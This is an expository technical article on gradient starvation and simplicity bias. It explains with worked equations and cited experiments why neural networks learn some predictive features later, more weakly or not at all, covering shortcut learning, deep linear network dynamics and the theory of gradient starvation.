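# Gradient starvation and theories of why networks neglect harder features

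## What does it mean for training to suppress a feature?

A neural network classifier usually has more than one clue to the right answer. In most collections, a photograph of a cow shows grass as well as the animal's shape. Either clue predicts the label, but training often produces a network that uses one far more than the other. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognize cows well on pasture but fail when the cow is on a beach.

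Here, a feature is any function of the input that carries information about the label. Feature suppression occurs when a network learns a predictive feature later, more weakly or not at all because another feature is present. A related term, simplicity bias, refers to the tendency of trained networks to rely on simpler features, under some stated measure of simplicity. Gradient starvation is one mechanism that can produce suppression. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*.

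### Logits, margins and residual weights

Most of the theory concerns binary classification. Each training example is an input x with a label y, which is either +1 or −1. The network maps x to one number, the logit f(x). The logit's sign gives the predicted class, and the formula 1/(1+exp(−f)) converts the logit into a probability for class +1. The margin, m = y·f(x), is the logit multiplied by the label. It is positive when the prediction is correct, and it is larger when the network is more confident in the correct class.

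Cross-entropy loss, also called logistic loss when there are two classes, is log(1+exp(−m)) for an example with margin m. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, about 4.02 at a margin of −4 and 0.018 at a margin of +4. It never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers it a little further. Gradient descent computes how the average loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Theorists, including Tachet des Combes and colleagues, often take the continuous-time limit, in which the learning rate shrinks towards zero, because the sequence of steps then becomes a smooth curve and a differential equation gives each weight's rate of change at time t.

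A single example contributes r·y·∂f/∂w to the change in a weight w, where ∂f/∂w is the sensitivity of the logit to that weight and r = 1/(1+exp(m)) is the residual weight at margin m. The residual weight is 0.98 at a margin of −4, where the network gets the example badly wrong, and falls to 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.018 at 4. An example that the network already classifies correctly with confidence therefore contributes almost nothing to further learning, whichever feature produced the confidence.

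Gradient starvation is the suppression of one feature by another that occurs in the same examples. The other feature raises the margins, the residual weights fall, and the suppressed feature loses most of the gradient it needs to be learned. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) give this account in *Gradient Starvation* for networks that minimize cross-entropy.

### Core features, shortcuts and groups

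A core feature determines the label in every environment of interest. A shortcut, or spurious feature, correlates with the label in the training data, but the correlation can disappear or reverse at test time. Examples where the shortcut agrees with the label form the majority groups, and examples where it disagrees form the minority groups. The minority fraction, q, is the share of training examples in the minority groups.

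Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining photographs of birds with photographs of backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, with about 5 percent on the opposite background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network averaged 97.3 percent accuracy on test images, but only 60.0 percent on its worst group, where a group is a combination of bird type and background. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which hair colour is the label and gender the shortcut, average accuracy was 94.8 percent and worst-group accuracy 41.1 percent. The networks had correctly classified at least 99.9 percent of the training images in every group, so they had fitted the exceptions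 without learning a rule that carried over reliably to new ones.

When the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses at test time, accuracy can fall below chance. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour agrees with the label in 80 to 90 percent of training images but only 10 percent of test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1 percent accuracy on the training set and 23.7 percent on the test set. This result needs cautious interpretation because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that reads only the digit's shape can reach at most 75 percent accuracy.

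*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons a network might prefer one feature to another. The first is predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the training labels, and the second is availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. The preference is puzzling when a network favours the more available feature beyond what its predictivity warrants.

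Medicine provides more realistic examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to identify hospitals, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and combined that with each hospital's pneumonia rate. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists classifiers that used chest drains, a treatment for a collapsed lung, as a proxy for the condition.

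Neglecting weaker features can be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that if the dominant feature also holds at test time, failing to learn the weaker ones protects the network from overfitting, that is, from fitting accidents of the training sample. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) develops a related idea by modeling learning as data compression. In this model, a complex feature improves compression overall only once there are enough examples. With too few examples, the learner relies on a crude shortcut, but limited data can also keep it from learning a complex cue that holds only in the training environments. The paper's experiments on a variant of Colored MNIST follow the predicted sequence.

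A comparison of optimizers also shows that whether suppression does harm depends on which feature is suppressed. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples, with Muon, a newer optimizer that tends to learn both features at once. On digits with an added spurious pixel, SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright.

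### Four outcomes under one name

"The network did not learn the core feature" can mean four things, and an experiment that establishes one of them may provide little evidence about the others.

The weakest claim is that the network learns the feature later, meaning that its influence rises after another feature's within a single training run. *Position* (2026), which argues for a science of training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between class averages, then covariances, and then more complex statistics. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that the spurious part of its model grows faster early in training if the shortcut's strength, discounted for the examples on which it misleads, exceeds that of the core feature. Order alone does not establish suppression, because the later feature might have taken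 just as long without a competitor and may still catch up.

To show that a competing feature slows the learning of another, researchers need a control run in which the competing feature is absent or uninformative. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) made this comparison in *Complexity Matters*, using artificial features built from logical functions of binary inputs. They counted the training passes a network needed to master the core feature with and without a correlated shortcut. The shortcut slowed learning considerably, but the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with it on 99 percent of examples. Their main experiments drew fresh examples throughout training. With a limited dataset, the same delay led to worse final performance, so a researcher who looked only at the finished network could easily mistake a delay for a permanent failure.

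The third claim, that the network never learns the feature, is much stronger. The best-known evidence for it comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which randomizes part of the input, such as by replacing the simple feature in each example with a value drawn independently of the label. If this reduces accuracy to 50 percent and makes the logits look like a random reshuffling of the old ones, while randomizing everything else changes nothing, the output depends on the simple feature alone. Networks trained on images that join a digit to a photograph of a car or truck behaved this way and ignored the vehicle, although it predicted the label perfectly.

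A finite experiment can show only that a network had not learned the feature by the time training stopped. Proving that it would never learn the feature requires a theorem about the limit of training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way of finding networks that do attend to the vehicle on the same task, so the earlier result does not mean that no network can learn the feature.

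Finally, a feature can be decodable even when the output doesn't use it, meaning that a new linear layer trained on the network's hidden activations can recover the feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on images that joined a simple digit to a harder image, with the digit always matching the label. Accuracy was 0 percent on the worst group of test images, where the two halves disagreed. Yet when the harder half was another digit or an item of clothing, a new linear layer recovered it with high accuracy. When the harder half was a car or truck, recovery worked well only if some training examples broke the correlation.

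The same researchers trained a network on Waterbirds without any minority images and measured 38.4 percent worst-group accuracy, which rose to 94 percent when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The joined images are cleaner evidence on this point, because the Waterbirds network had previously trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and may have learned to recognize birds there.

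A feature the network doesn't use may also be hard to decode. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained a small network on data with an easy feature and a harder one, where the harder one matched the label 90 percent of the time. The network preferred the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80 percent of the time, and a decoder could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. In their image experiments, where colour and shape predicted the label equally well, shape was less decodable in some layers after training than before.

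Being able to decode a feature from a network also doesn't mean the network uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this point about hospital identity and cites an experiment that removed most of the information about the hospital from a pathology model's features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the score for recognizing the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the score for recognizing disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

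### Two features in a linear model

A model with no hidden layer shows how much of this follows from the shared residual weight alone. Each input consists of two numbers, x₁ = a·y and x₂ = b·y, where y is the label and a > b > 0, so either number predicts the label perfectly. The model computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and starts with both weights at zero.

The margin is m = a·w₁ + b·w₂ for every example, so all examples have the same residual weight r at any moment. In continuous time,

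dw₁/dt = a·r and dw₂/dt = b·r.

Whatever the value of r, the first weight grows a/b times as fast as the second, and since both start from zero, they stay in the ratio a to b. Their contributions to the logit are a·w₁ and b·w₂ in size, so the ratio of the contributions is a² to b². With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the weaker feature supplies 0.25/1.25, or one fifth, of the logit throughout training. Any loss that depends only on the margin m gives the same split, including squared error, which equals (1−m)² for labels of ±1. Switching from logistic loss to another such loss changes only the speed of learning.

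With logistic loss the timing also has an exact solution, m + exp(m) = 1 + (a² + b²)·t. The stronger feature's contribution to the margin reaches 1 at about t = 3. The weaker feature's contribution reaches 1 only at t = 122, when the total margin is 5. If the weaker feature were the only one, its contribution would reach 1 at about t = 11. So even the simplest possible model learns the weaker feature later than the stronger one, and about eleven times more slowly than it would alone. But it still learns the weaker feature, whose contribution keeps growing for as long as training continues and always makes up a fifth of the total.

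When two features share the margin, accuracy can still make it look as if training eliminated the weaker one. If the stronger feature is a shortcut that contributes 4 of a training margin of 5, reversing it at test time changes its contribution to −4. The core feature still contributes +1, so the margin is −3 and the model gets every example wrong. If a researcher randomizes the shortcut instead, accuracy is exactly 50 percent, just as it would be if the model ignored the core feature. The logits differ between the two cases, because this model produces ±5 and ±3, while a model that used only the shortcut would produce only ±5. Zero accuracy on a reversed group is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nothing about the core feature.

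Theories of suppression have to explain what reduces a fifth to nothing or nearly nothing, and unequal strength alone is not enough. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues where neither feature was perfectly predictive, linear models stayed close to the statistically optimal balance between the two, while a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias towards the more available one. The linear result fits the algebra, since when both features are sometimes wrong, the logistic loss of a linear model has its minimum at finite weights, which compensate for the scale of the inputs. The example also holds a and b fixed throughout training. In a network with a hidden layer, gradient descent also changes how strongly each feature reaches the output, and a feature with an early lead can then grow faster because of it.

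## What sets the order in which features are learned?

In the one-layer model above, the sizes of the two inputs determine how fast each weight grows. With a hidden layer, a signal passes through two weights, and the gradient for each weight contains the other as a factor. Small weights therefore grow slowly at first and faster as they get larger. Deep linear networks are the simplest models with this property. They multiply the input by two or more weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, so they can compute only what a single matrix could, but they learn it very differently.

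Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved the training of these networks exactly. They assumed a squared-error loss and a learning rate small enough for the continuous-time limit. They also assumed that the inputs are whitened, meaning that all input coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated. The initial weights had to be small, balanced between the layers and aligned with the task.

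Alignment is defined using the input-output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each input coordinate is associated with each output coordinate. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs one combination of inputs with one combination of outputs, and its singular value, s, measures how strongly the two are associated. In this theory, a feature is the input side of a mode, which is narrower than the general definition. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode separates animals from plants, and weaker modes separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree.

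### The equation for one mode

Suppose the weight g carries a mode from the input to the hidden layer and the weight h carries it on to the output. The network's current strength for that mode is u = g·h, the correct strength is s, and the remaining error is s − u. Gradient descent gives

τ·dg/dt = h·(s − u) and τ·dh/dt = g·(s − u),

where the time constant τ is the inverse of the learning rate. By the product rule, τ·du/dt = (g² + h²)(s − u). Balanced weights have g = h, so g² + h² equals 2u and

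τ·du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, and growth slows as u approaches s. Starting from u₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

The mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s)·ln((s − u₀)/u₀). From a starting strength of 0.001, this takes 1.33τ for a mode with s = 3 and 3.45τ for one with s = 1. The table compares these modes with those of a one-layer network that starts from zero on the same whitened inputs, where each mode's strength follows s·(1 − exp(−t/τ)).

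| Network and mode | 10% of final strength | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, s = 3 | 0.97τ | 1.33τ | 1.70τ |
| Two layers, s = 1 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ |
| One layer, any s | 0.11τ | 0.69τ | 2.30τ |

The order comes from depth. In the two-layer network, the weaker mode is at only 3 percent of its final strength when the stronger one reaches 90 percent, whereas in the one-layer network every mode reaches a given percentage at the same time.

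Smaller initial weights make the stages more distinct. From a starting strength of one millionth, the two modes reach half strength at 2.49τ and 6.91τ. The ratio of these times rises from 2.6 to 2.8 and approaches 3 as the starting strength shrinks, so the learning time scales as 1/s apart from a logarithmic factor. The weaker mode still takes 2.2τ to climb from 10 to 90 percent, but the wait before the climb is much longer, which appears on a loss curve as a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

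Saxe and colleagues tested the 2013 solution on 32 items whose 1,000 properties came from a simulated family tree. Linear networks with small random initial weights followed the predicted curves closely, even though the weights weren't aligned with the task. A network with tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, behaved similarly, but they warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem. They expected the solution to become less accurate once a network's units leave their nearly linear range.

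### When a late feature catches up

The equation for each mode contains no terms from the others. In the example above, the mode with s = 1 reaches half strength at 3.45τ whether or not a mode with s = 3 is present, and both modes eventually reach full strength. This theory therefore predicts an order of learning without feature suppression.

The independence depends partly on the aligned start. With random starting weights, different modes initially overlap in the hidden layer, and the full equations contain terms that push them apart. This competition delayed learning somewhat in the 2013 simulations. Having fewer hidden units than modes has a more serious effect, because the only stable end point then keeps only the strongest modes, one per unit. The stronger features occupy all the units and prevent the network from learning the weaker ones.

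A feature can also go unlearned when no other feature competes with it. In the 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues analyze a category hidden in noisy data and find a threshold below which the network does not learn it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the number of items in the category times the number of properties they share must exceed about 1,265. The network therefore learns a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties (a product of 1,600) but not one of 30 items sharing 30 properties (900).

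The same paper shows how a temporary delay can produce a wrong answer. Partway through training, the deep network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises and then falls. It rises because the network has learned that the salmon is an animal, and some animals in the data fly, but it hasn't yet learned the mode that separates birds from fish. One-layer networks provably never show this rise and fall.

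### Saddle-to-saddle learning

The plateaus occur when training passes near saddle points, where the loss is flat to first order but falls in some directions. The first saddle is the point where all weights are zero. Every gradient is zero there because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor. A network with small initial weights stays near this saddle until its strongest mode has grown. It then approaches another saddle, where it has fitted that mode and the rest are still close to zero, and the process repeats. This order depends on the optimizer, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* shows that a simplified version of Muon grows all modes at the same speed.

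In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extend this explanation beyond linear networks. They show that a solution available to a small network reappears as a point of zero gradient in any wider network with the same architecture. They also find paths between these points along which the wide network behaves like a narrower one. In their account, a simple function is one that needs few effective units. A unit can be a neuron, an image filter or an attention head, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in its input.

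Their theorem for two-layer linear networks gives the size of the lag between stronger and weaker modes. Suppose the initial weights have size ε, and the strongest mode and the next have singular values s₁ and s₂. When the weights for the strongest mode reach order 1, those for the next mode have size about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). The lag shrinks as the two singular values get closer. When all the singular values are equal, no mode lags behind another, and only the initial plateau remains.

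Sometimes the initial weights set the order instead of the data. In a simplified form of attention, Zhang and colleagues find that one attention head grows faster than the others because it happened to start with larger weights. They illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v², in which a weight's growth rate equals its square. If two weights start at 0.002 and 0.001, the smaller has only roughly doubled by the time the larger reaches 1. Adding heads narrows the gaps between their starting values and shortens the plateaus, whereas adding width to a linear network has little effect on its plateaus.

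The theory of the dynamics covers two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their weights. Evidence for deeper and more realistic networks is less complete. Large random initial weights generally remove the stages, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that tanh networks show them in general. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analyze how training leaves the saddle at zero in networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. In the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which means at least twice as large at layer 16. They suggest that such networks then visit a sequence of saddles, but their theorem covers only the first escape.

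Small initial weights, greater depth, noisier batches of examples and an explicit penalty on large weights each strengthen a network's tendency to learn some components of a task before others, according to work reviewed in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026).

Learning one feature early can also make a later one easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, relate training time to the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new input coordinates a network must learn at once. They conjecture that training time grows as the number of input dimensions raised to the power of the leap or of 2, whichever is larger. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3. Adding x₁ to it lowers the leap to 2, because the network can learn x₁ first and then needs only two more coordinates. With 100 input dimensions,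 this reduces the conjectured time from on the order of a million steps to ten thousand.

### Correlated inputs

Two features that predict the same label are usually correlated, so assuming whitened inputs excludes the case where suppression matters most. The number of outputs also matters. A binary classifier with one logit has a correlation matrix with one row, and therefore one mode, which mixes all the features. Zhang and colleagues name linear networks with one output as an exception to saddle-to-saddle learning, because a single hidden unit can represent the whole solution. Any order in which these networks learn features must therefore have another source.

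Unequal variance across input directions is one source of this ordering. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) studies two-layer linear networks with one output and inputs that vary much more in one direction than in any other. From small initial weights, the network first grows along the direction in which input and output correlate most. It then turns towards the correct solution at a speed that depends on the variance in the remaining direction.

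One of their simulations has 21 times as much variance in the dominant direction as in any other. That direction accounts for only 9 percent of the squared length of the correct weight vector, but by their formula it makes up about 98 percent of the direction in which the network first grows. High variance gives an input an early advantage well beyond its importance for the task. The network later corrects the imbalance because only one set of weights fits all 10,000 examples in 30 dimensions. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies the mode-by-mode approach to networks that process sequences of inputs correlated over time.

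The correction isn't guaranteed when several solutions fit the data equally well. Watanabe and colleagues note that when there are fewer examples than input dimensions, a fully connected linear network with small initial weights ends close to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. The earlier two-feature example, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, also has many solutions, because any weights that satisfy w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1 give every example a margin of 1. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4, so the weaker feature still supplies a fifth of the output, as it did without a hidden layer.

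Adding a layer does not give the stronger feature a growing advantage here, because both inputs feed the same hidden units. The inputs' sizes are always in the ratio 1 to 0.5, so gradient descent changes each unit's two incoming weights in that ratio too.

### Two separate paths to one label

The result changes if each input has its own path through the network, as in a model with one branch for images and another for text. What follows is an illustrative calculation rather than a published result. Each path consists of two balanced weights, and w₁ and w₂ now stand for the products of the weights on the two paths. Both products start at w₀ = 0.001. The margin is m = a·w₁ + b·w₂, and both paths learn from the same residual, which for squared error is r = 1 − m once constant factors go into the unit of time. The steps that gave the mode equation now give

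dw₁/dt = 2a·r·w₁ and dw₂/dt = 2b·r·w₂.

In Saxe and colleagues' solution, each mode has its own error, s − u, which stays large until the network learns that mode. Here a single residual serves both paths. If R is the residual accumulated since the start of training, that is, the area under the curve of r over time, then

w₁ = w₀·exp(2aR) and w₂ = w₀·exp(2bR).

Training ends when the margin reaches 1. For a = 1 and b = 0.5, this happens at w₁ = 0.984 and w₂ = 0.031. The weaker path's weight is about 3 percent of the stronger path's, and the weaker path contributes 1.6 percent of the output. In the one-layer model, these figures are 50 percent and 20 percent.

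The weaker path never catches up, because no residual remains to drive it. Trained alone, it would have learned to produce the whole output, reaching half of it at t = 7.6. With the stronger path present, the margin passes 0.9 at about t = 4.6, before the weaker path has grown much. This is feature suppression in the strict sense, since removing the competitor changes what the network learns. The shared residual alone can't explain why the suppression is so severe, because the one-layer model has a shared residual too. Because each path grows in proportion to its current size, a twofold difference in input strength becomes a thirtyfold difference in weight.

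When the stronger path supplies nearly all the output, the weaker path's final weight is approximately w₀^(1 − b/a). The exponent has the same form as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, with input sizes in place of singular values. The suppression therefore depends heavily on the initial weights and on how unequal the features are. The weaker path ends at 0.1 percent of the stronger one when w₀ = 0.000001, and at 34 percent when w₀ = 0.1. With b = 0.9 and the original w₀ of 0.001, the ratio is 52 percent, compared with 90 percent in a one-layer model. Adding a third weight to each path, while keeping the starting product at 0.001, lowers the ratio for b = 0.5 from 3 percent to 0.6 percent.

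Theorists call the two-path model a diagonal linear network, in which each input coordinate has its own chain of weights. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) describes earlier proofs that, as the initial weights shrink towards zero, the two-layer version moves from saddle to saddle and ends at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. The paper extends the analysis to deeper diagonal networks. In the two-feature example, putting all the weight on the stronger input gives a sum of 1, while the fully connected network's solution, 0.8 and 0.4, gives 1.2. The diagonal network therefore ignores the weaker feature completely in the limit of small initial weights. Very large initial weights lead instead to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which uses both features.

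## How does learning one feature starve another of gradient?

In the two-path model above, the stronger path used up the shared residual before the weaker one had grown. That model used squared error and gave each feature its own path. Gradient starvation applies the same idea to cross-entropy and to features that share a network. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a theorem about features that occur with different frequencies. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) kept the name but redefined it in terms of feature strength, and proved their own theorem. The two theorems differ in what counts as a feature, what they compare, and whether training time matters.

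### A common feature and a rare one

Suppose every example of one class contains feature 1, and a share p of them, called the coverage of feature 2, also contains feature 2. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so any example with feature 2 belongs to the first class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues study how much a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units learns about feature 2. In their model, a feature is a block of input coordinates that either holds fixed values or is filled with zeros.

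The analysis assumes that any two examples of the same class have a positive inner product, meaning that they point in broadly the same direction, and that examples of different classes have an inner product of zero or less. This makes the classes linearly separable, and the paper acknowledges that the assumption is very strong. The analysis also assumes that, at the start of training, each hidden unit responds to examples of only one class and its outgoing weight has the sign that favours that class. The paper proves that both of these conditions then hold throughout training. An example changes only the units that belong to its own class, so each class can be analyzed separately.

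If a class has only one unit, and that unit's outgoing weight starts out large enough and with the wrong sign, the unit's response to its class shrinks to zero and learning stops. The network then gives that class a probability of 0.5 forever. A feature can therefore go unlearned because of the initial weights, even when no other feature competes with it.

Take one hidden unit for class +1. Let g₁ and g₂ be its incoming weights for the two features, each of length 1, and let h be its outgoing weight. An example with feature 1 alone has a margin of h·g₁, and an example with both features has a margin of h·(g₁ + g₂). Call their residual weights r₁ and r₁₂. In continuous time,

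dg₁/dt = h·[p·r₁₂ + (1 − p)·r₁] and dg₂/dt = h·p·r₁₂.

Examples with both features update both weights, but the remaining examples update only g₁. Those examples can therefore keep increasing g₁, which lowers r₁₂, the only residual weight from which feature 2 learns.

Once g₂ is positive, examples with both features have the larger margin, so r₁₂ is smaller than r₁. Replacing r₁ with r₁₂ in the first equation gives dg₁/dt ≥ h·r₁₂ = (dg₂/dt)/p. The weight for feature 1 therefore grows at least 1/p times as fast as the weight for feature 2, so if g₂ starts at or below p·g₁, it stays there.

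This limits the network's confidence on an example that contains only feature 2. Suppose training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. The examples with feature 1 alone reach this threshold last, when h·g₁ = log((1 − δ)/δ). The logit for feature 2 alone, h·g₂, is at most p times as large. If the threshold is 99.99 percent, h·g₁ is 9.21. With p = 0.1, the logit for feature 2 is at most 0.92, which corresponds to a probability of 72 percent.

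| Coverage of feature 2 (p) | Maximum confidence on feature 2 alone, at 99% on feature 1 | Maximum at 99.99% on feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 52% |

The theorem limits the network's confidence on examples with only feature 2, but the network still assigns them to the right class because h·g₂ is positive. The paper therefore overstates the result when it concludes that the network is unable to classify these examples. Low confidence does matter when cues conflict. At p = 0.1, a cue that contributes a logit of 1 in the other direction would outweigh feature 2.

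The limit also rises as training continues, but extremely slowly. At p = 0.1, the network can reach 99 percent confidence on feature 2 only after its doubt about feature 1 has fallen to about 10⁻²⁰. The paper proves that the logit grows no faster than the logarithm of training time, so no practical training run would get that far.

The condition that g₂ starts at or below p·g₁ gives feature 1 a head start, which is partly unfair according to the paper's appendix. A relaxed version of the theorem adds a term for the initial weights. If both incoming weights start at 0.1 and h equals g₁ when training stops, the maximum rises from 72 to about 77 percent.

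The theorem doesn't cover training without the competing feature, but we can use the same equations to illustrate that case. With p = 0.1 and small initial weights in the ratio 1 to p, a numerical solution gives about 68 percent confidence on feature 2 alone when confidence on feature 1 reaches 99.99 percent. If we remove feature 1 from every example and train for equally long, confidence on feature 2 reaches about 99.8 percent. Low coverage slows the learning of feature 2, but the large loss of confidence comes from competition with feature 1. When training stops, the residual weight of the examples with both features has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.00005.

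### Does the brightened-dogs experiment test frequency?

To test the idea on real images, Tachet des Combes and colleagues altered 12,500 cat and 12,500 dog photographs. They squeezed the pixel values of every cat image into the range from 0 to 127 and those of every dog image into the range from 128 to 255. They then trained a network similar to VGG16, a standard 16-layer image classifier, without regularization. It scored 100 percent on the training images and on test images altered the same way, but 43.2 percent on unaltered test images. They concluded that the network used only brightness because features such as whiskers occur far less often than the brightness difference.

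The result shows reliance on brightness, but the experiment never varies how often a feature occurs. Brightness also differs from whiskers in other ways, since the alteration shifts every pixel and any single pixel reveals the label. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues, the alteration made brightness both perfectly predictive and highly available. The untouched images were also unlike the training images, none of which had pixels from both halves of the range. That mismatch may have caused some of the errors, and the paper gives no score for the same network trained on normal images. As in the earlier linear example with a reversed shortcut, low accuracy doesn't prove that the network had learned nothing else.

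In the paper's own theory, signal strength also affects learning speed. For a class made up of copies of one example, a two-layer network learns at a speed proportional to the length of the input vector times the class's share of the data. Doubling either halves the time needed to reach a given confidence, apart from a small correction for the initial weights. In a network with N layers of weights, input length enters the growth equation as length^(2/N). At 16 layers, doubling the length therefore raises the speed by only 9 percent, while doubling the class's share still doubles it. This formula requires even stricter assumptions about the initial weights, so it is of little use for predicting how a real image network learns.

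A later paper, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026), makes the overlap between frequency and strength explicit for linear networks in the linearized regime, trained on data that form clusters. When the cluster centres are perpendicular, the speed at which the network learns a cluster's direction depends on the cluster's share of the data times the squared length of its centre. The network therefore learns the direction of a cluster with a tenth of the examples and a centre of length 3 as fast as that of a cluster with nine tenths of the examples and a centre of length 1. The paper's formula for the trained network, which assumes squared error, implies that the network also responds equally strongly to the two centres.

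Two other experiments by Lim and colleagues separate strength from frequency better than the experiment with brightened dogs does. The first varies strength, using a small patch that marks 95 percent of the digits in one class and 5 percent in the other. Enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels made the shortcut better aligned with the directions that a linearized network learns fastest. The second varies frequency, using four clusters whose centres have equal length but which contain different numbers of examples. The final decision boundary shifted towards the larger clusters when examples varied widely within each cluster, but frequency had no visible effect on it when the clusters were tightly packed.

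Neither experiment tests the 2018 theorem directly. A direct test would add a mark of fixed size to a varying share of the images in one class, keep another reliable feature in every image of that class, and measure the network's confidence on images that carry only the mark.

### Features as directions in a linearized network

*Gradient Starvation* defines features differently. In the linearized regime, the logit is f(x) = φ(x)·θ, where θ is the change in the network's parameters since the start of training. The vector φ(x) lists how sensitive the logit is to each parameter at the start and stays fixed during training. For simplicity, the theory measures the logit relative to its initial value.

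Multiplying each φ(x) by the example's label and stacking the results gives a matrix with one row per example and one column per parameter. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into directions, as it did the input-output matrix of a deep linear network. Each direction in parameter space is a feature, and its singular value, s_j, is the feature's strength. A further set of numbers, u_ij, records the weight of feature j in example i. The network's response to feature j is

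z_j = Σ_i u_ij·m_i,

the sum of the margins over all examples, with each margin multiplied by the feature's weight in that example.

Features in this sense need not match anything a person would pick out, such as colour or shape. For the class with one common and one rare feature, at p = 0.1, a linear model that takes the two features directly as inputs has a first singular direction of feature 1 plus 11 percent of feature 2. Its second direction is feature 2 minus 11 percent of feature 1. Changing p changes both the directions and their strengths, so strengthening one feature while holding everything else fixed may not correspond to any simple change in a dataset.

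The training loss in this theory is cross-entropy plus weight decay, a penalty of (κ/2)·|θ|² on the size of the parameter change, where the coefficient κ sets how heavy the penalty is. Following the parameters directly leads to coupled equations that are hard to solve. The paper instead uses a dual formulation, an equivalent problem with one variable a_i for each example, restricted to values between 0 and 1. The variables change according to

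da_i/dt = η·[log((1 − a_i)/a_i) − m_i(a)],

where η is a learning rate and m_i(a) is the margin that the current values of a imply for example i. The logarithm keeps each variable between 0 and 1, while the margin term pushes the variables down.

The process stops when a_i = 1/(1 + exp(m_i)), so at the optimum each dual variable equals the residual weight r_i of its example. The response to feature j is then

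z_j* = (s_j²/κ)·Σ_i u_ij·r_i,

where the asterisk marks the value at the optimum. A feature's response depends on its own strength and on the residual weights of the examples that contain it. If another feature raises the margins of those examples, the residual weights fall and so can the response.

The dual variables do not affect one another when all features have equal strength or when each feature belongs to a single example. Starvation therefore requires unequal strengths and features that overlap in the same examples.

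### What the 2021 theorem proves

Feature i starves feature j if increasing the strength of i lowers the network's response to j at the training optimum, or dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0. The printed definition has dz_i* in place of dz_j*, which would describe a drop in the response to i itself. Theorem 2 shows that this is a slip, because it proves dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

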